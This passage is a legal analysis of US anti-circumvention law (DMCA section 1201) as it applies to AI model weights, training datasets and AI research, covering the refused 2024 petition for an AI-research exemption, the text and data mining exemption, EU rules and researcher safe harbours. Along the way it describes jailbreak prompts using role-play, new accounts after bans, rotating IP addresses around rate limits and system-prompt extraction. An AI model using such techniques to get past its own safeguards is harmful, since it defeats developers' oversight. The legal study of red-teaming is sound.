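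Even then, a court might treat the program and the weights separately, and hold the thief liable for decrypting the program but not the weights. In *MDY* the judges considered different parts of one game separately, and Gonzalez Rogers distinguished between pages with and without copyrighted content. A court that follows *Chamberlain* would also ask how the circumvention relates to infringement. A thief who copied the whole package would have copied the program too, which might be enough to establish that connection, but one who extracted only the weights would have a better defence.

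The developer could also recover little money. Statutory damages are set per act, and a thief may need to decrypt a model only once. The developer would then receive at most $2,500 for a file that may have cost hundreds of millions to produce. It could claim its actual losses instead, but if the violation concerns only the program, the thief will argue that those losses exclude the value of the weights. An injunction would be more useful, provided the thief hasn't already shared the file.

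#### Text inside the weights

Another possible argument is that the weights themselves contain copyrighted text, because models memorise parts of their training data, and that encrypting the weights therefore controls access to that text. Like the claim that weights are a protected compilation, this could backfire on the developer, who would also have to show that the text's authors had authorised the encryption. Google failed to show this for its licensed images. The argument is safer for text that the developer commissioned and owns, such as answers by hired experts, but the developer would then have to prove that the model had memorised that text and could reproduce it.

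Anti-circumvention law fits distillation even less well. A company that opens thousands of false accounts to query a model is doing something similar to SerpApi's disguised searches, and a court might well call it circumvention. But the company obtains mostly machine-generated text, which lacks the human author that US copyright requires.

#### Datasets

Section 1201 suits training datasets much better. If a company encrypts expert-written answers in which it owns the copyright, an outsider who breaks the encryption probably violates the statute. The token needed to download a gated dataset from Hugging Face is also a plausible access control, though the claim is weaker if someone has lawfully posted the same files elsewhere without a gate.

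A company that built its dataset by scraping the web would again have to prove that the writers had authorised the lock. It could probably sue as an injured person without owning any copyright, but the writers are unlikely to have authorised a lock on text that the company took without asking.

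## Research exceptions to the anti-circumvention rule

Suppose a university researcher breaks the encryption on 1,000 e-books so that a program can measure how fictional dialogue has changed. The analysis may well be fair use, but a court that follows *MDY* could still hold her liable for breaking the encryption. Congress anticipated this problem when it passed section 1201, and included several permanent exemptions and a procedure for granting temporary ones every three years.

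### How the three-yearly rulemaking works

Anyone can petition for a new exemption. The US Copyright Office sorts the petitions into classes, invites three rounds of written comments and holds hearings. Its head, the Register of Copyrights, must consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. The Register then sends a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision.

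According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), petitioners have the burden of proving that section 1201 will more likely than not hinder lawful uses of a particular class of works during the next three years. They cannot meet this burden if something other than section 1201 is the obstacle, even if the use is lawful and valuable. The Register also weighs five factors, including the effects on teaching and research and on the market for the works.

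An exemption lasts three years. Its supporters can then request renewal in a short petition, which normally succeeds unless opponents give substantial reasons against it. Any change in the wording requires a full new petition. The Librarian granted two exemptions in the first cycle, in 2000. In 2024, Register Shira Perlmutter recommended more than two dozen, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). They range from repairing farm vehicles to preserving old video games.

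These exemptions lift only the ban on bypassing access controls. The separate ban on supplying tools remains, so the law may allow a researcher to bypass a control but forbid anyone to sell her the software to do it. NTIA's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024) warns that this could make exemptions worthless in practice, because most of the people they cover need someone else's help. A large university can have its own programmers write the software, but a small college may not have any. An exemption also does not excuse a breach of contract or an infringement of copyright.

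### The petition on AI research

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models to study their biases. His supporters included HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, the Hacking Policy Council, and a group of academics. They asked for a broader exemption covering research on "trustworthiness", including discrimination, copyright infringement and harmful images. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) records that they repeated this request to the Copyright Office in August 2024. An existing exemption covered good-faith security research, but a model that discriminates between housing applicants may not have a security flaw in the usual sense.

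The supporters' best evidence concerned companies suspending or closing accounts. *Masterkey*, a study of prompts that make chatbots ignore their restrictions, left Baidu's Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts. Midjourney banned a researcher who reported that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material, and added a threat of legal action to its terms. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney closed those too without refunding his subscriptions. The academics said that the risk of losing an account could deter researchers who needed it for other work, and that possible liability under section 1201 added to the deterrent.

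The opponents objected to the breadth of the request and the evidence for it. The organisations that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs pointed out that manufacturers now put AI into players and televisions, so an exemption for any program on a device that runs AI could let people bypass the protection on films. The supporters' proposed wording made this a reasonable concern. The Joint Creators, a coalition of copyright owners, added that the supporters had not identified which technical measures they needed to bypass. They argued that the real obstacle was the platforms' terms of service, which the Copyright Office cannot change. They also thought it too early to make new law for AI through this procedure.

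To address the concern about films, Perlmutter considered a narrower exemption, limited to generative AI services that run on the provider's own servers. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably lawful. She thought all four fair use factors would favour the researchers if their work involved any copying that could infringe copyright. She still recommended refusing the petition, and the Librarian agreed.

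### Why the Register refused it

Perlmutter examined accounts, rate limits and safeguards against harmful model answers. She concluded that researchers could get around these obstacles in the ways they had described without violating section 1201.

A password check is a typical access control, and hacking it could violate the statute. But the researchers had described opening new accounts after a ban or borrowing a colleague's account. In both cases they would be entering a valid password, and most district courts have held that this is not circumvention, even if the user has no permission to use the password.

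Rate limits restrict how many requests a user may send in a given time. Perlmutter did not think a rate limit met the statute's definition of an access control, because the user only has to wait, without supplying information or completing a process. A program that waits longer after each error message is complying with the limit. She also doubted that switching network addresses was circumvention, but she had little evidence and relied on one court's ruling.

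The safeguards include separate filters, hidden instructions and training that teaches the model to refuse. A jailbreak prompt may get past them, for example by putting a forbidden question inside a role-play. The system processes this prompt like any other, so Perlmutter did not see how it disables or bypasses a technical measure. The filters also let through an almost unlimited variety of ordinary questions without requiring a key. She thought it unclear whether chatbot users gain access to any copyrighted work, partly because nobody has conclusively determined whether copyright covers models.

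On this analysis, the researchers' difficulties came from the platforms' control of their own services. Midjourney could have closed the accounts even if the Librarian had granted the exemption. Perlmutter also noted that many of the studies the supporters cited had tested ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Bard without apparent trouble. She saw a risk that an exemption for researchers would imply that everyone else who used the same techniques was breaking the law.

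NTIA agreed with her about accounts and rate limits but supported the exemption. It thought a jailbreak prompt could violate section 1201 if it extracted a system prompt that the model had been trained not to reveal. NTIA also gave more weight than she did to researchers' statements that they feared liability. The statute still matters when the terms of service ban the same conduct, because violating section 1201 may cost researchers more than a breach of contract. If each of 10,000 test prompts counted as a separate act of circumvention, statutory damages would be between $2 million and $25 million.

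Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, attributed disagreements between NTIA and the Office to their different roles. NTIA tends to consider policy, while the Office asks what section 1201 authorises it to do.

Perlmutter was right that an exemption would not stop account bans. Her demand for examples of abandoned research is more debatable, because a study that nobody starts leaves little evidence. Still, the researchers could have described such a study in a statement. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues that the supporters cited, gave no specific example of research that section 1201 had prevented.

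### A partial win

The Hacking Policy Council asked the Copyright Office to clarify which techniques were lawful, and it got much of what it wanted. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the reasoning good news because the Office explained that using jailbreak prompts or creating new accounts does not by itself violate section 1201. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* takes a similar view. A university lawyer worried about a project can now cite this analysis, which, unlike an exemption, does not expire.

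Courts do not have to follow the analysis, however, and Perlmutter based it on limited evidence. In Google's suit against SerpApi, a federal judge accepted in 2026 that disguising bots as people would count as circumvention. A researcher who runs automated tests from changing network addresses therefore takes a greater legal risk than one who types prompts into an ordinary account. Contracts and computer-misuse law still apply to both.

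The reasoning about valid passwords does not depend on the user's motive either, so a company that opens thousands of accounts to distil a model could also rely on it. The clarification may therefore weaken developers' section 1201 claims against distillation.

### The exemption for text and data mining

Text and data mining is the automated analysis of large collections of works to find patterns. A film scholar might use it to measure how average shot length has changed across 5,000 films. The Librarian first granted an exemption for such research in 2021.

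Under the regulation, the person who circumvents the access control must be a researcher at a non-profit institution of higher education, or a student or IT employee acting on the researcher's instructions. The exemption covers films on DVD, Blu-ray or digital download and electronically distributed literary works, provided the purpose is scholarly research or teaching. It excludes collections compiled specifically for text and data mining, so a researcher cannot use the exemption to bypass the protection on a dataset that a publisher sells for that purpose. Commercial AI developers cannot use the exemption to collect training data.

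The institution must have lawfully acquired each work, and must either own the copy or have a licence with no time limit on access. This rules out a streaming subscription or an e-book that expires after a year. Buying 5,000 films on disc at $15 each would cost $75,000, excluding the cost of copying them. The condition protects sales but makes large studies difficult for poorer universities.

A university that removes the locks has to protect the resulting collection, or corpus. It can agree on security measures with copyright owners. Otherwise, it must use the measures that protect its own highly confidential information, and describe them to a copyright owner who makes a reasonable request. The standard therefore varies between universities. One that runs a hospital probably protects confidential files more strictly than a small arts college does. The regulation also restricts when researchers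 may read or watch the works, so that the corpus is not used as a free library.

#### What changed for outside researchers in 2024

Before 2024, researchers from other universities could use a corpus only to collaborate with the team that had built it or to replicate that team's results. Someone with a new question had to build another corpus. Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that a university may now give researchers at other non-profit universities access for their own mining research or teaching, even if those universities do not own copies of the works. The outside researchers must use secure connections and authenticated credentials, and they may not receive a copy of the corpus.

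If ten universities each build a corpus of the same 10,000 novels, ten networks will hold unencrypted copies of the books. Under the 2024 rule, one university can keep the only set and run the other universities' searches on it. This leaves fewer copies to steal, although publishers may also sell fewer. The arrangement resembles the narrow interface that RAND recommends for model weights.

The protection still depends on what the researchers can take away. At about a megabyte each, 10,000 novels take up 10 gigabytes, which someone could transfer in a little over two hours at 10 megabits per second. At the same rate, 5,000 films of 5 gigabytes each would take about 231 days. An egress limit therefore helps protect films but does little for books, so for those the university should restrict the output itself, for example to word counts and short extracts.

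#### Leaks, lost licences and contracts

Copyright owners have good reason to worry about these collections, because a corpus of unencrypted books would be valuable training data and the publishers could not recall it after a leak. At Hugging Face, one account with excessive permissions helped intruders reach several clusters, and few university libraries have as much security expertise. Remote access reduces the number of copies but adds accounts that someone might steal or misuse.

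Copyright owners can also lose licence income. A publisher may offer its own mining service, and some universities will not pay for it if they can use another university's corpus for free. Excluding ready-made mining collections and commercial developers limits this loss without eliminating it.

University libraries usually get electronic books and journals under licence, and Authors Alliance complains that publishers can use the licence terms to take away researchers' fair use rights. The exemption does not override such terms, and it offers little help to researchers who collect posts from websites with anti-bot systems. Stoltz (2026) warns in *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge* that Reddit's suit against SerpApi and Perplexity threatens that kind of research.

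NTIA fully supported the 2024 expansion. The expansion seems a sensible compromise, since ten universities can do the research with a single unencrypted corpus. Copyright owners would have more reason to trust it if universities also had to let an outsider test their security, because a description of security measures is weak evidence that they work.

### The 2027 cycle

The U.S. Copyright Office began the next rulemaking on 9 June 2026 and set 24 August as the deadline for petitions. On 28 October it issued a notice of proposed rulemaking, Federal Register document 2026-21939. The Office had reviewed 43 renewal petitions, and the Register of Copyrights intends to recommend renewing all existing exemptions except the one for repairing medical devices, according to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Opponents gave substantial reasons against that exemption,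 so its supporters will have to make their case again.

The Association of Research Libraries (ARL, 2026) reports that the text and data mining exemption is among those set for renewal. Authors Alliance and the Library Copyright Alliance had petitioned for it. If the Librarian approves the renewals, they will last from October 2027 to October 2030.

The notice groups the remaining requests into ten classes, including the contested medical device exemption. The Copyright Office's summary also mentions a class on software repair. Van der Sar's *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content* describes petitions from people who want to copy films from their own discs for personal use. Neither account mentions a class on AI research or data mining, but neither lists all ten, so it is unclear whether AI researchers have requested an exemption again. Renewing the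 current mining exemption does not require a new class.

Supporters of new exemptions must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026. Opponents have until 22 February 2027, replies are due on 22 March, and hearings are in the spring. Anyone who missed the August petition deadline will normally have to wait for the next cycle, which would bring a new exemption into force in October 2030. NTIA criticised this slow timetable after the 2024 decision because AI may raise new problems between cycles.

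The officials in charge may also change. Techdirt reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill in June that would transfer several powers from the Library of Congress to the Register, whom the president would appoint. The Senate would also have to pass it. Mondaq's *U.S. Government Backs Fair Use For AI Training In OpenAI Copyright Litigation* (2026) reports that Perlmutter remains in office while courts consider the Trump administration's attempt to remove her.

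### Mining and technical locks in the EU

The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows more people to mine works than the US exemption does, but it generally does not let them circumvent technical protections themselves. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) distinguishes a narrow exception for scientific research from a broad one that applies unless the copyright owner opts out.

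Under the research exception, universities, other research organisations, libraries and museums may copy works they can lawfully access. They must store the copies securely and may keep them to verify their results. In 2024 a Hamburg court applied this exception to LAION, a non-profit that had created a public dataset of image links and descriptions. A research organisation does not qualify if a company controls it and gets preferential access to its results.

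Commercial developers can use the broad EU exception unless the work's owner opts out. For online material, the owner must opt out in a machine-readable form. A robots.txt file may therefore have more legal effect in the EU than in the United States. The judge in *Ziff Davis* held that such a file is not an access control, but it may reserve the owner's rights under EU law.

If a technical lock prevents permitted mining, the researcher normally has to ask the copyright owner for access. If the owner does not provide it voluntarily, the EU member state must take appropriate measures to make the owner do so. This also applies to the broad exception, unless the owner has opted out. Owners may still take measures to protect the security and stability of their servers, such as limiting bulk downloads, if these go no further than necessary.

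| | US mining exemption | EU research exception | EU broad exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Researchers at non-profit universities, and students and IT staff they direct | Research organisations, libraries, museums and similar institutions | Anyone |
| Access to the works | Copy owned by the institution, or licence without a time limit | Any lawful access | Any lawful access |
| Can the owner opt out? | No | No | Yes |
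| Can a contract prevent mining? | Usually | No | Yes |
| May the researcher break a lock? | Yes | Generally no, but can request access | Generally no, but can request access unless the owner has opted out |
| How long copies may be kept | No fixed limit | As long as research requires, including verification | As long as mining requires |

A US researcher with suitable discs can therefore start work without asking the studio, while a European one may depend on the studio or a government agency. But the European researcher is better off if a publisher's contract forbids mining.

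#### The Commission's consultation

The European Commission is reviewing these rules and held a consultation that ended on 3 November 2026. It asked about a standard format and a central registry for opt-outs, and about requiring web crawlers to identify themselves. It also asked whether courts should presume that developers had used a work if they had not met their transparency obligations. Slaughter and May note that the Commission has not endorsed any of these options.

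Copyright owners told the Commission that they struggle to enforce opt-outs, sell licences and get paid for AI training. A registry would address part of this problem, because a developer could check one list instead of interpreting millions of websites. It would not stop a developer who ignored the list, so owners would also need records of what went into training. AI companies, which want clearer rules and access to good data, would also benefit from a common format.

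Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) supports a standard and a registry but asks for a much broader research exception. Neither contracts nor technical locks could override it, and universities could use it in partnerships with companies. Creative Commons also wants researchers to be allowed to share mining datasets publicly so that others can reproduce their work.

Reproducibility is a good reason to share data, but publishing a dataset of complete books would let anyone download them, including AI companies that would otherwise need a licence. Commercial partnerships carry a similar risk if a company uses a university mainly to collect data. The US model of access to a guarded corpus would let researchers do much of the same checking of results without distributing the books. It would work less well for research that depends on training a large model, because the host would also need to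 provide the computing power.

### Promises not to ban or sue researchers

Perlmutter's reasoning leaves the problem of account bans to the companies that run the models. Longpre and colleagues propose that these companies promise researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. The technical safe harbour would protect those researchers from losing their accounts.

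The legal promise could give researchers much of what they wanted from the Copyright Office. Section 1201 forbids bypassing a technical measure without the copyright owner's authority, so a developer can remove most of the risk for its own software by authorising the research in advance. It can also waive claims under its terms of service, but it cannot bind prosecutors or other companies. HackerOne told the Copyright Office that a developer may take part in a bias-reporting programme while the separate platforms that run its model do not.

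A company's promise to protect good-faith research offers little protection if the company can decide afterwards that the research was not in good faith. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that Anthropic's and Meta's policies gave the companies sole discretion to decide this. A company with that power could withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it. Promises that cover only security flaws also leave out much of the research on bias and other harmful outputs that led to the petition.

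However, companies have reasons for wanting this discretion. A jailbreak prompt looks much the same whether a researcher or a criminal sends it. If a company protected everyone who claimed to be a researcher, criminals and distillers would make the same claim. Perlmutter was also concerned that large numbers of unauthorised tests could make it harder for a company to offer free or cheap services. Publishing a successful attack can also help others misuse the model, although the studies submitted to the Copyright Office included precautions such as shortening harmful outputs or giving only a few examples.

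Checking researchers in advance would address many of these concerns. An approved researcher could use an identified account with an agreed volume of requests, and the company could log her jailbreak attempts without automatically banning her. But if the company chose the researchers, it could exclude its critics. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or other independent bodies choose, or having an independent reviewer assess account suspensions. Independent selection seems the better option for planned studies, but people who discover a problem during ordinary use still need a way to appeal a suspension.

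Researchers protected by a safe harbour may still not know which model they are testing. The academics complained that platforms change models during a study without documenting it, do not always disclose which model is answering, and sometimes stop showing the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. Secrecy about model versions is hard to justify on security grounds, but hiding the scores makes it harder for a thief's accomplice to read weights hidden in the answers. A company could resolve this conflict between research and security by showing the scores only to approved researchers under a strict egress limit.

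An account is not enough for researchers who need to alter a model's weights. To avoid another leak like LLaMA's, they could work on a single secured copy held by a host, as outside researchers do with a text and data mining corpus. The host could not let them take a modified model away, because it would also be a complete set of weights.
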